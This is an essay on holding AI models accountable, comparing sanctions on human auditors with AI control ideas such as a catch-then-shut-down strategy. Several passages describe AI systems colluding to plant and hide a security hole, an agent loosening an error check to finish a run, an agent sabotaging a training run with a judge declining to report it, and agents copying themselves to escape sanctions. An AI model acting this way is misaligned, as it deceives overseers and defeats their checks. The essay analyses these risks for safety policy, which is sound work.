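# Sanctions, reputation and the catch-once strategy for holding AI models accountable

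## The problem: an auditor with nothing to lose

A sanction is a penalty for what someone did, such as damages, a ban or the loss of a licence. Societies use sanctions to keep people honest when they have authority over other people's money or safety. They also rely on reputation, meaning what others believe about a person or firm from its record, and the future business or trust that depends on that belief. AI models now do some of the work that carries this authority, including checking other AI models, but a model has no money, licence or career to lose. What could replace those stakes is an open question in AI safety. One possible answer is to catch a misbehaving model once, shut it down and use the evidence.

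### A chain in which everyone can lose

Company auditing shows how the human arrangement works. In the United States, a listed company prepares its accounts and an independent accounting firm audits them. A regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), then inspects the accounting firm. Mondaq's *What Directors Should Be Asking About The Audit And The Auditors Now*, an account of an evening with a PCAOB board member, calls the board the auditor of the auditors. Its inspectors work at the four largest firms year-round and review 50 to 60 of their audits a year. They choose audits by risk, so they are more likely to review the audit of a company that closed a complicated deal last year. The board publishes its findings. Auditors therefore sign off accounts knowing that someone better informed may later review their work.

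Everyone in this chain has something to lose. A finance director who falsifies figures risks dismissal and prosecution, and an audit partner who lets them pass risks losing clients, fees and the right to practise. The PCAOB's inspectors answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, which oversees the PCAOB and approves its budget. The 2026 budget was 9.4% smaller than the previous year's and cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42% (SEC, 2026). The SEC presented the cuts as a way to save money, not as a penalty, but its power over pay gives it leverage over the PCAOB.

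### Models in place of people

Now suppose AI models keep the company's books and the audit firm sends in an AI auditor, a model that checks another model's work or conduct and reports what it finds. Regulators are already considering parts of this change. When the PCAOB asked for public comment on its strategy in spring 2026, one board member wanted views on updating audit standards as companies and auditors use AI more, and the new chairman raised the use of AI in the board's own inspections, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). In November the board split its enforcement division into five units and named one of them the Super Intelligence Unit, according to Ceresney, June and Flinn's *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (2026).

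An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a ledger into an output such as a report or a command to a computer. During training, the developer's software runs the model on vast quantities of text and tasks and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs score better. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line or can determine it just by inspecting the weights afterwards. An instance is one running copy of a model. A developer can run thousands of instances at once, and stopping one leaves the weights and the other copies unchanged.

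This already makes the AI version of the chain odd, because the bookkeeper and the auditor may be two instances of the same model rather than two people with separate careers.

That matters most if the model is scheming, meaning that it deliberately pursues aims its developer would reject and hides that it is doing so. Redwood Research studies how to use AI models safely even if they are working against their developers. Its *Catching AIs red-handed* describes a scenario inside an AI company in which one instance, working as a programmer, slips a security hole into important software. A second instance, acting as the auditor of that code, joins the fraud by carefully avoiding any test that would expose the hole. A third uses the hole to try to take full control of a computer in the data centre.

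Human reviewers collude too, but a person who joins a fraud risks their own future. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) compares a computational scientist with an AI agent, each responsible for a physics simulation that keeps failing. Either could get the run to finish by loosening a check meant to reveal errors. The scientist knows they may personally face consequences for doing so. The agent may correctly predict that the shortcut will hide a fault and still take it if its task rewards a finished run, because it does not bear the consequences. People can alter the agent afterwards, restrict its tools or switch it off, but DeBardeleben calls these engineering controls and argues that none of them gives the agent a stake in what happens next. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) attributes this gap to the fact that sanctions act on a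 person's body, assets and feelings, none of which an AI agent has in the ordinary sense.

The AI version of the chain still has some sanctions, since clients can sue the audit firm and the regulator can fine it. DeBardeleben takes seriously the reply that this is enough, because nobody tries to hold an autopilot or a medical device to account and the law deals with the makers and users instead. But liability reaches the model only through the firm's earlier choices about which model to use and what to give it access to, so the model has nothing at stake when it decides whether to report a false entry.

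### Accountability as a sequence

"Accountability" is often used loosely, and a stricter definition helps to identify what is missing. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers, such as a superior, court, parliament or audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

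Scholars have disputed whether that last step belongs in the definition, and some hold that explanation, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens includes it because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes one, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, have no formal power to punish and still get results. The forum that judges also need not be the one that acts. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister.

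Most of this sequence is still possible when the actor is a model. A model can give an explanation of what it did and answer questions about it, and people can judge the answers, but it cannot face a consequence. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work with AI, calls this "sanction incapacity", the impossibility of applying a meaningful sanction when the actor at the centre of the complaint cannot suffer one. This also weakens the earlier steps, since the sanction is what compels an actor to take part in the process at all, as Kun (2025) points out in *Can AI be Accountable?*. A scheming model has a reason to lie and risks nothing by doing so, which makes its answers unreliable.

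Kun adds a final step, updating the AI, because the purpose is better conduct in future. With a person, the sanction produces the update. An auditor who lost a bonus over a careless file, for example, is more careful with the next one. With a model, engineers can skip the sanction and change the weights directly. That is an advantage, provided someone has noticed the misconduct and the change works.

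### Four things a sanction does

When a regulator strikes off an auditor for hiding a fraud, the sanction serves several purposes. Any replacement for it may serve only some of them.

A sanction deters an actor who expects it and wants to avoid it, so deterrence mostly works before anyone breaks a rule. An auditor who knows that regulators strike people off, and would hate to be struck off, never hides the fraud. The sanction also deters others, because every colleague who hears of the case revises their own estimate of the risk.

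Being struck off also incapacitates, which means it prevents further acts by removing the ability to commit them. An auditor without a licence cannot sign another set of accounts, whatever they want or have learned from the experience. Becker (1974) makes the same point about prison in *Crime and Punishment*, the founding text of the economics of crime. Prison reduces offences for a time because people cannot commit them while inside. The same penalty often both incapacitates and deters, so it is easy to mistake one effect for the other. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US National Institute of Justice, distinguishes the two, describing prison as good at keeping offenders off the street but long sentences as poor at deterring crime.

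Finally, a sanction informs everyone else. Clients learn whom to avoid, and investors learn which accounts to reread. The legal scholar Shapira argues that law shapes behaviour by producing information as well as by punishing, and that company directors who are unlikely ever to pay damages themselves still fear what a lawsuit will reveal. In his account, the damaging fact must first come out, spread widely and gain credibility, and people must then trace it to a deep flaw that is likely to recur. A settlement that brings in a large fine but keeps the documents sealed fails to inform others in this way.

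The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) lists reform alongside deterrence and incapacitation as a way punishment may reduce crime, and notes that punishment also expresses censure. For an AI model, the obvious counterpart to reform is retraining, which needs no sanction. Censure matters to victims and the public, but it does little to stop a model from acting unless something in the model responds to it.

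### The arithmetic of deterrence

Deterrence is the one job on the list that a simple inequality can describe. Let p be the chance that the actor gets caught, S the loss if that happens, and G the gain if it does not. An actor who weighs only these things holds back when

p × S > (1 − p) × G

The left side is the expected loss from the act and the right side the expected gain. Doing nothing counts as zero.

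Suppose a client offers an audit partner $200,000 to overlook a false entry. The partner estimates that exposure has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $3 million in fines, lost earnings and lost standing. The expected loss is 0.10 × $3,000,000, or $300,000, and the expected gain is 0.90 × $200,000, or $180,000, so the partner refuses. If the chance of exposure falls to 5%, the expected loss drops to $150,000 and the expected gain rises to $190,000, so a partner with no scruples takes the money. If G is the bribe and S is the loss from exposure, the tipping point is a G / (G + S) chance of exposure, which is 6.25% here.

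The formula assumes that an offender who gets caught forfeits the gain. In Becker's own model, the offender keeps the gain and is punished as well. For a risk-neutral offender, the condition then becomes p × S > G, and the tipping point in the example rises to about 6.7%.

If S is zero, the left side is zero whatever the value of p. At a 99% chance of detection the expected gain is still $2,000, with no expected penalty to offset it. At 100% the two sides are equal, so the actor gains nothing by trying but also loses nothing. In Becker's version the offender keeps the full $200,000 even when detection is certain. Better monitoring makes cheating less rewarding and may block the harm, which matters a great deal, but it does not give an actor with nothing to lose a reason to refrain from trying, or from trying again.

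According to NIJ, the certainty of being caught deters people from crime far more strongly than the severity of the punishment. This finding can mislead when applied to close surveillance of AI models, because the people in that research had something to lose. Certainty multiplies S, so it deters only if S is more than zero, which it can be even when the sanction is mild.

Gain and loss here don't imply feelings. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses words such as "want" in a purely behavioural sense, in which an agent is something that acts in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. In that sense, G is whatever a model's conduct tends towards, and S is whatever sets it back. The inequality also leaves out conscience. Most auditors would refuse the $200,000 without calculating whether it was worth the risk, and a model whose training went well may have no G to pursue.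 With S at zero, though, training has to provide all the restraint that conscience and fear together provide in a person.

### Catch once, then shut down

Developers using the catch-once strategy set up monitoring good enough that a scheming model will probably get caught before it can do irreversible damage, and they decide in advance how to respond. They do not try to give the model something to lose. A catch is the discovery of an act that is strong direct evidence of deliberate wrongdoing by the model, like the planted security hole and the review that steered around it. After one confirmed catch, the developer stops using every instance of the model and uses the evidence to decide what to do next. Redwood Research, which calls this a catch-then-shut-down plan, expects the evidence to be useful outside the company too, because researchers could study the caught behaviour in detail, and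 proof of a scheming model might make governments more willing to cooperate or legislate.

Whether this is equivalent to what a human auditor stands to lose depends on the purpose of the sanction. The strategy looks strong on incapacitation, since withdrawing a model stops every copy of the offender at once, which no professional body can do to a person. It could also be strong on information, because a flaw in the weights is the kind of deep and recurring fault that Shapira's last stage requires, but only if the developer discloses it. Deterring the model itself is harder, because shutdown is a loss only for a model with some continuation value, meaning something it would gain, by its own aims, from being left running without attempting anything forbidden. If that value is zero, S is still zero. It is unclear who else the sanction would deter, since the remaining instances disappear with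 the one that was caught, and a successor model may never learn of the case or have any reason to care. All four purposes also depend on the developer being willing to switch off a product its customers are paying for.

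## How liability, discipline and reputation restrain human auditors

A company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different firm next year. This gives the auditor a reason to please the company and little reason to tell investors the truth. But if an audit firm approves false accounts, investors can sue it, a regulator can fine or ban it, and its other clients can leave. Research suggests that such losses change what auditors report, but mainly when someone is checking their work.

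### Who imposes the loss, and when

Investors who lose money on a company with false accounts can sue its auditor for damages. Under the main anti-fraud rule in the United States, they have to show that the auditor knew the accounts were misleading or was reckless about it. Cases often end in a settlement, which the firm pays years after the audit. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, list several settlements by Arthur Andersen, once one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. It paid $27 million over its audits of the refuse company Waste Management, $110 million over the appliance maker Sunbeam and $217 million over the Baptist Foundation of Arizona.

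The right to sue also makes large audit firms more attractive to investors, because a rich firm can compensate them if an audit fails. Economists call this the insurance role of auditing. A firm facing lawsuits can therefore lose clients simply because it is running out of money to pay claims.

If regulators show that an audit broke professional standards, they can fine, censure or ban the firm, individual auditors or both, even if no injured investor has come forward. In the United States, the PCAOB and the SEC both discipline auditors of listed companies, and the SEC can also take an auditor to court. Discipline can be slow, and the law requires the PCAOB to keep an investigation confidential until it reaches a settlement or a final decision. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has observed that firms therefore try to "slow roll" their cases so that the public learns of them only several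 years later, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026).

Clients can leave an auditor within weeks, without having to prove anything. The firm then loses fees that support its partners and staff. Companies have a reason to leave an auditor that investors distrust, because those investors may also distrust the companies' accounts. But switching is expensive, since a company has to find another firm with room for it and the new auditor has to learn the business from scratch.

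These restraints also reinforce one another. In 2025 the PCAOB interviewed more than 250 chairs of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's auditor. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that the chairs consider inspection reports an important guide to a firm's quality, and look especially at trends in the firm's faults and how it compares with its rivals. A firm can therefore lose business over an inspection that never leads to a fine.

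### Reputation where nobody sues

It is hard to tell from American cases whether reputation alone restrains auditors, because the largest firms have both the best reputations and the most to lose in court. Andersen began to lose clients in 2000, well before the scandal that destroyed it. Those clients may have left because they no longer trusted its audits or because they had noticed how much it was paying in settlements.

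Japan offered a cleaner test of reputation, because lawsuits against auditors were almost unknown there. Skinner and Srinivasan studied ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). ChuoAoyama audited Kanebo, a cosmetics company whose managers had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Prosecutors charged three of the firm's auditors, who pleaded guilty in March 2006. On 10 May the financial regulator ordered ChuoAoyama to suspend its audit business for two months from 1 July, a harsher penalty than the modest fine the Japanese financial world had expected.

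ChuoAoyama audited 469 listed companies in the financial year before the suspension. The following year, the two firms into which PwC split it audited 362 between them. ChuoAoyama lost 23.7% of its clients that year, whereas the other large firms lost about 1% in most years. Skinner and Srinivasan estimate that, after allowing for size, growth, debt and other influences, having ChuoAoyama as auditor raised a company's chance of switching auditors by about 23 percentage points. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave, which makes sense if they have the most to gain from accounts that investors believe.

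The evidence counts against the possibility that clients left because they expected the firm to close. The regulator had scheduled the suspension to begin after the reporting season, partners showed no sign of leaving, and the client departures stopped after July. These clients were also not following a trusted partner to a new firm, since different partners signed their accounts before and after the switch. The closure came later, for another reason. In December 2006 serious accounting irregularities emerged at Nikko Cordial, another client, and two months later PwC announced that it would wind up Misuzu, the larger of the two successor firms.

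Even in Japan, though, damage to an auditor's reputation was not enough on its own to drive many clients away. ChuoAoyama's client count fell only from 471 to 469 in the year when prosecutors arrested Kanebo executives and searched the audit firm's offices. Clients left in large numbers only after the regulator suspended the firm, which also made leaving easier because they now had to look for a temporary auditor anyway. The share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients fell only slightly as the bad news came out, but the news emerged over such a long period that a larger effect would have been hard to detect.

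*Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) examines a similar case in Germany, an accounting scandal at ComROAD, a listed company that KPMG audited. German law gave auditors substantial protection from shareholders' claims, with a low cap on damages, so fear of lawsuits could explain little of the market's reaction. The share prices of KPMG's other clients fell when news of its involvement came out, and an unusually large number of clients left KPMG that year. Most of those that left were small, recently listed companies like ComROAD. Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have been getting rid of risky clients, which would produce the same pattern. They consider this less likely at ChuoAoyama, which was trying to keep as many clients as it could.

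Other evidence is weaker. Skinner and Srinivasan cite work by Lennox on British audit failures between 1987 and 1994, which found that clients generally stayed with the auditor afterwards. Clients also differ in how much they care about reputation. Murase, Numata and Takeda, in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors*, found that the former ChuoAoyama clients that cared most tended to move away from Misuzu.

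Reputation keeps an auditor honest only if the people choosing the auditor want an honest report. If they want a lenient one, a reputation for leniency brings in business.

### The Gujarat experiment

That had happened in the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. Factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so evidently many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

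In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly selected about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for the new rules. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.

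In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants that had stayed on the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The false reporting was especially clear for suspended particles, a common air pollutant. Auditors reported 73% of those readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

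The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not eliminate them. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, while the back-checks found 14% in that range.

The same audit firms gave some factories false passes under the old system while reporting truthfully on others under the new one, so the new system did not get these results by attracting more honest auditors. Nine firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once, which let the researchers compare each firm's readings under the two. A reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if the firm took it under the new rules. The difference is less certain after accounting for the pollution that the back-checkers measured, but it is in the same direction.

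About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants on the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

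Only the back-checks raised the chance of detection; the other changes altered the auditor's incentives. Random assignment and central payment removed the reward for lying, because the factory could no longer choose a lenient auditor or pay extra for a good result. Under the bonus scheme, inaccuracy could cost an auditor up to 17,500 rupees per audit, a third of the top rate. The higher fee may also have given auditors more to lose if the regulator dropped them.

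These changes depended on one another. A bonus for accuracy requires someone to measure accuracy, and without back-checks, auditors could have taken a higher fee without reporting more accurately. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the changes because the researchers introduced most of them together. The bonus is a partial exception because it came a year later. When it took effect, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for the trend at both groups of plants, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest.

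The results cover one state and one kind of audit over two years. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect could fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Certainty against severity

Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator could strike off an auditor for filing an inaccurate report and void the auditor's reports on other plants. But its review of the reports was mostly a formality, so an auditor who lied had little to fear. The new system set no explicit penalty in its first year, yet its auditors reported higher pollution from the start.

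This fits NIJ's point that certainty deters more than severity, which draws on a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. Gujarat is not a clean test, because the reform also removed the reward for lying, but a smaller result from the last season of the experiment comes closer. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate at plants on the old system, where there had been no back-checks before. The firms had apparently realised that someone might check those plants too. The penalties there had not changed, and the researchers did not pass the results to the regulator or use them to set pay. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative.

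They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. A well-paid official has more to lose, but that matters little if an audit is unlikely. In the deterrence inequality, a larger S has little effect if p is close to zero.

The severity of penalties mattered more to Gujarat's factories. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. The cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest audits made every polluter more likely to be caught, but only those facing a heavy penalty had much reason to clean up.

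### Removing the auditor altogether

Sometimes the sanction puts an auditor out of business, as happened to Arthur Andersen in 2002. The firm had already reached a then-unprecedented settlement with the SEC over its audits of Waste Management, which included a $7 million fine and a permanent injunction against further violations. Then Enron, an energy company it audited, collapsed in an accounting scandal, and Andersen revealed that its staff had shredded audit documents. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002.

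According to Barton's research, cited by Skinner and Srinivasan, 95% of the clients' moves to other auditors came after the indictment. By then clients had good reason to doubt that the firm would survive, so their departure shows little about how much they cared about its reputation. A jury convicted Andersen that June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

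The BF Borgers case is a closer human parallel to removing an AI model after it is caught. On 3 May 2024, the SEC charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with deliberate and systematic failures in audits and reviews that were used in more than 1,500 company filings. The SEC (2024) found that, at his direction, staff had copied the working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that had never happened and an independent review that BF Borgers had skipped, although the rules require one before a firm can issue its audit report. Across 369 clients, the SEC found that at least 75% of the filings containing the firm's work relied on audits or reviews that broke the standards.

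The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million. Both accepted a permanent ban from practising before the SEC as accountants, without admitting or denying the findings. The ban took effect that day, more than three years after the earliest filing in the case. It incapacitated the firm by ending its work for every listed client.

Removing BF Borgers at such short notice was hard on its clients. Quarterly reports were nearly due, and every listed company that had relied on the firm needed a new auditor to review its figures. Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024) warned that these companies were unlikely to file on time. The SEC also had to relax a disclosure rule that normally requires a response from the old auditor when a company changes firms, because BF Borgers could no longer deal with the agency.

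BF Borgers' reputation had not kept new clients away. Donald Trump's media company hired the firm 37 days before the SEC charged it with fraud, according to ABC News' *The SEC charges Trump Media's newly hired auditing firm with 'massive fraud'*. Clients and investors could not see the fabricated papers, which were in the firm's own files.

Closing an audit firm also does not necessarily stop its auditors from working. The SEC banned Borgers personally, but when PwC wound up Misuzu, it arranged for staff and clients to move to other audit firms. Many of the companies that moved in 2007 kept the same partners signing their accounts, now for a different firm.

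### Are the sanctions too weak?

Critics of this system can point out that scandals keep happening, sometimes at firms that have already been penalized for an earlier one. Andersen's settlement over Waste Management did not prevent the Enron scandal. ChuoAoyama had links to frauds at Yaohan Japan, Yamaichi Securities and Ashikaga Bank before Kanebo, and the irregularities at Nikko Cordial came to light within months of the audit firm's suspension. Firms can often settle without admitting fault, which makes it easy to regard a fine as a cost of doing business.

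Repeated scandals do not prove that sanctions fail to deter, because nobody can count the false audits that sanctions prevented. The Gujarat study is more informative because it compared two systems running at the same time. Auditors responded strongly to better incentives and regular checks, but the threat of losing their certification had not kept them honest under the old system. In the United States, a few large firms with valuable names dominate the market, yet Duflo and colleagues argue that recent history there suggests reputation cannot keep audits reliable without regulatory oversight.

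That oversight is changing. In January 2026 the SEC filled four of the PCAOB's five seats with new appointees, and SEC chairman Paul Atkins promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors" (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). The PCAOB brought fewer enforcement cases in 2025 than in 2024, even before its budget was cut. It has delayed a new quality-control standard for audit firms, and the PCAOB's chairman wants public comment on which requirements are unnecessary (Mondaq). By August the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

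Meanwhile, the SEC began recruiting in March for a group dedicated to pursuing auditors, even though its overall staff had shrunk by 18%. Ryan Wolfe, chief accountant of the SEC's enforcement division, said the group would target fundamental failures and that he did not expect it to second-guess auditors' judgements. He gave a missing independent review, one of the faults at BF Borgers, as a classic example of such a failure, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*.

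In August the SEC replaced the short-lived group with a Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit, which investigates companies' accounts and the quality and independence of audits. The new unit brings together existing staff and adds no new legal powers (Mondaq, *SEC Forms Beefed Up Enforcement Unit To Focus On Public Companies*, 2026). One of the PCAOB's five new enforcement units covers the large global networks and another covers the firms outside them, each with its own chief, lawyers and accountants (Bramwell, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, 2026).

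The penalties the two agencies can impose have changed much less than their staffing and organisation. If American auditors respond as those in Gujarat did, the effect of these changes on their honesty will depend largely on how often someone rechecks their audits. The PCAOB is still deciding how its inspections should work.

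## Why these sanctions do not reach a model, and proposals to make them reach it

For sanctions on human auditors to work, the offender has to own something, remain identifiable afterwards, care about its future and foresee the loss when deciding what to do. BF Borgers, the audit firm that the SEC banned, met these conditions. It had money to pay a fine, a name that clients could learn to avoid and a business to lose, and its owner could have foreseen what would happen if anyone examined the copied working papers. A model may be able to foresee a sanction, but it usually doesn't meet the other three conditions. Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed ways to make models meet them, but most of these proposals would create new risks.

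### Where the consequences land

DeBardeleben calls the mismatch between people and models "accountability asymmetry". An institution can cut the pay, standing or freedom of a person who misuses the authority it gave them. When an AI agent misuses the same authority, the consequences fall on the people around it. The company that deployed the agent pays the damages, and engineers investigate and repair it. The company and the engineers have plenty to lose, but they did not choose the agent's action.

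DeBardeleben classes retraining a model after an incident as engineering feedback rather than punishment, because the prospect of retraining played no part in the model's choice at the time. Retraining can still look like punishment, since both follow misconduct and aim to change later behaviour.

Better foresight does not make these sanctions work on a model. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that an AI system needs an internal model of the world to predict what its actions will do. DeBardeleben accepts that this would often make agents safer, because they could foresee more of the damage. But if the task rewards the wrong thing, the same ability helps an agent find shortcuts that are neater or whose harm appears later. In the deterrence inequality, such a system estimates p, its chance of getting caught, more accurately, but S, its loss if caught, is still zero.

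DeBardeleben would restrain the model through its surroundings instead of giving it something to lose, as other researchers propose. He would give an agent narrow permissions, make its actions reversible where possible, and have them reviewed by something different enough from the agent to notice what it missed or hid. He cites simulations by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. He presents separate review as a way to reduce risk, and it can fail if the reviewers share a blind spot.

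### Property to take

A court cannot fine a model that owns nothing. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point out that the law has dealt with similar problems. A ship can do great harm while its owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself. If the owners do not settle the claim, the court can sell the ship to pay it. Roman law allowed a slave to trade with a separate fund, the *peculium*, which also capped what the owner could lose.

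Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" for AI agents, in the form of registered capital or insurance that would cover any damage. Agents might also have to pay for their own computing from an account that closes when it is empty, so a large enough fine would stop them from running.

This would help victims, who could collect compensation without first identifying which person was at fault. It would do less to deter the agent if the money belonged to someone else. A fund that an audit firm sets aside for its AI auditor is still the firm's money, and the risk of losing it gives the firm a reason to be careful, as ordinary liability does. Insurance moves most of the loss from the firm to the insurer.

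Even if the agent did treat the fund as its own, the fund might have to be very large. Rearranging the deterrence inequality gives

S > G × (1 − p) / p

To deter the $200,000 bribe in the earlier example, the stake must exceed $200,000 if the chance of exposure is 50%, $1.8 million if it is 10%, and $3.8 million if it is 5%. Firms with weak monitoring would therefore have to tie up a lot of capital behind each agent. The penalty also cannot exceed the stake, so it cannot deter an agent whose possible gain is far larger. A scheming model that sees a chance to escape its developer's control permanently might be such an agent.

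### An identity the offender cannot shed

A sanctioned person can't easily become someone else, because changing one's body and relationships is difficult and expensive. Leibo and colleagues call this "identity friction". An AI agent, by which they mean a model together with its memory, data, tools and connecting software, has no such friction. After a sanction, it could copy itself and get new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which owners set up to carry on an old business without its debts. When Misuzu closed, its partners moved to other firms, but clients could still see who was signing their accounts.

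If an agent can replace its identity, the sanction costs it no more than the replacement. If new credentials cost $50 and the agent loses nothing else, the chance of exposure must be G / (G + S), or about 99.98%, to deter it from the $200,000 fraud.

Developers can also clear a model's record by releasing it as a new model. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who changes the weights of "Model A", which has a bad reputation, by 1% and releases the result as "Model A.1". There is no accepted rule for how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. A lenient rule would let offenders start afresh after trivial changes, but a strict one could keep penalising a model after its developer had corrected the fault.

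Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to make sanctions reach AI agents. The first would give each agent a permanent identifier, linked to a human operator where there is one, and require a deposit that the agent forfeits for violations. The companies that supply the underlying models would refuse to serve any agent without valid credentials, so a court could stop an agent from doing business by seizing its registration. The second would allow an agent to operate only as part of a network of supervisors, colleagues and organisations. If the agent caused harm, its supervisor might lose some capacity, its colleagues might go on probation and later agents from the same lineage might face closer scrutiny. A sanctioned agent would struggle to start again because someone else would have to vouch for its replacement and share the risk.

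Either scheme needs registrars, constant checks and broad cooperation. Group penalties also fall on agents that did nothing wrong. Leibo and colleagues fear that if human credentials were an easy way around the rules, poor people would sell theirs to AI systems. Idowu and colleagues add that heavy sanctions for collusion could make agents avoid useful cooperation.

These designs also leave out control of the underlying models, which matters most for scheming. Leibo and colleagues deal with agents and assume that the models' suppliers are already under adequate control. If the bad aim is in a model's weights, revoking one agent's registration leaves the same aim in every other agent built on that model.

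*How to Count AIs* illustrates the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. If the twins instead share all their aims, and each is satisfied when either succeeds, Anna has a reason to confess to whatever Betty does and to give her own property to Betty before a court can take it. A sanction has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

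Redwood Research's scenario, in which one instance plants a security hole and another steers its review around it, has the same problem. Stopping only the instance that planted the hole may be a small loss to the pair if they share an aim, but stopping both may punish an innocent reviewer if their aims come from separate instructions. Their behaviour may not show whether they share an aim, because two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals.

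### Companies run by AI

*How to Count AIs* proposes to avoid answering that question directly by creating a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. The company could hold property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. Its human owner would give an AI manager a secure digital key, which the manager could use to issue narrower permissions to other AI systems. For example, one instance might be allowed to view network settings and another to spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check these permissions against a public registry.

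Anything an AI did with a valid permission would count as an act of the company. The company could not escape liability by blaming a subordinate instance, because that instance would not be legally separate from the company. Investigators could also trace the permission back to the manager and the human owner.

The AI manager would then have a reason to choose its collaborators carefully. If it gave full control to a system with different goals, that system could spend the company's money on those goals or get the company sued. Companies that chose badly would run out of money and computing power, so the surviving companies would tend to be groups of AI systems whose goals fit together. This process would sort AI systems into units that a court could sanction, without anyone having to inspect their goals.

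*How to Count AIs* argues that holding human owners liable is not enough. An owner may be dead, bankrupt or abroad, and even a careful owner cannot monitor every decision an AI makes. The paper compares the AI to a Walmart employee who commits murder. Holding Walmart liable may sometimes help, but the law also needs a way to hold the employee accountable, because the employee knows the plan and can easily stop.

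*How to Count AIs* answers the objection that an AI may feel no fear or pain by arguing that incentives require only goal-directed behaviour. For example, an agent that finds its tools slow on old hardware may move the work to the cloud. Even bacteria move towards nutrients and away from toxins. A legal penalty works in the same way if it obstructs the agent's goal and the agent learns about the penalty while operating.

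This reply is convincing about feelings, but its examples make responding to a sanction look easier than it is. Slow hardware hinders an agent immediately, and a bacterium responds to chemicals around it. A fine, by contrast, is an uncertain loss that may come months later, so an agent has to connect its present choice to that loss and give the loss enough weight.

The A-corp also needs legal backing, because a pedestrian cannot check an AI-driven vehicle's credentials before being hit, and a buyer of illegal goods might prefer not to ask for them. *How to Count AIs* therefore proposes that governments eventually require registration and make businesses verify it. The proposal would keep limited liability for owners, at least at first, so victims might not recover losses that exceed the company's assets. Courts could still hold owners personally liable in cases such as fraud or inadequate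 funding.

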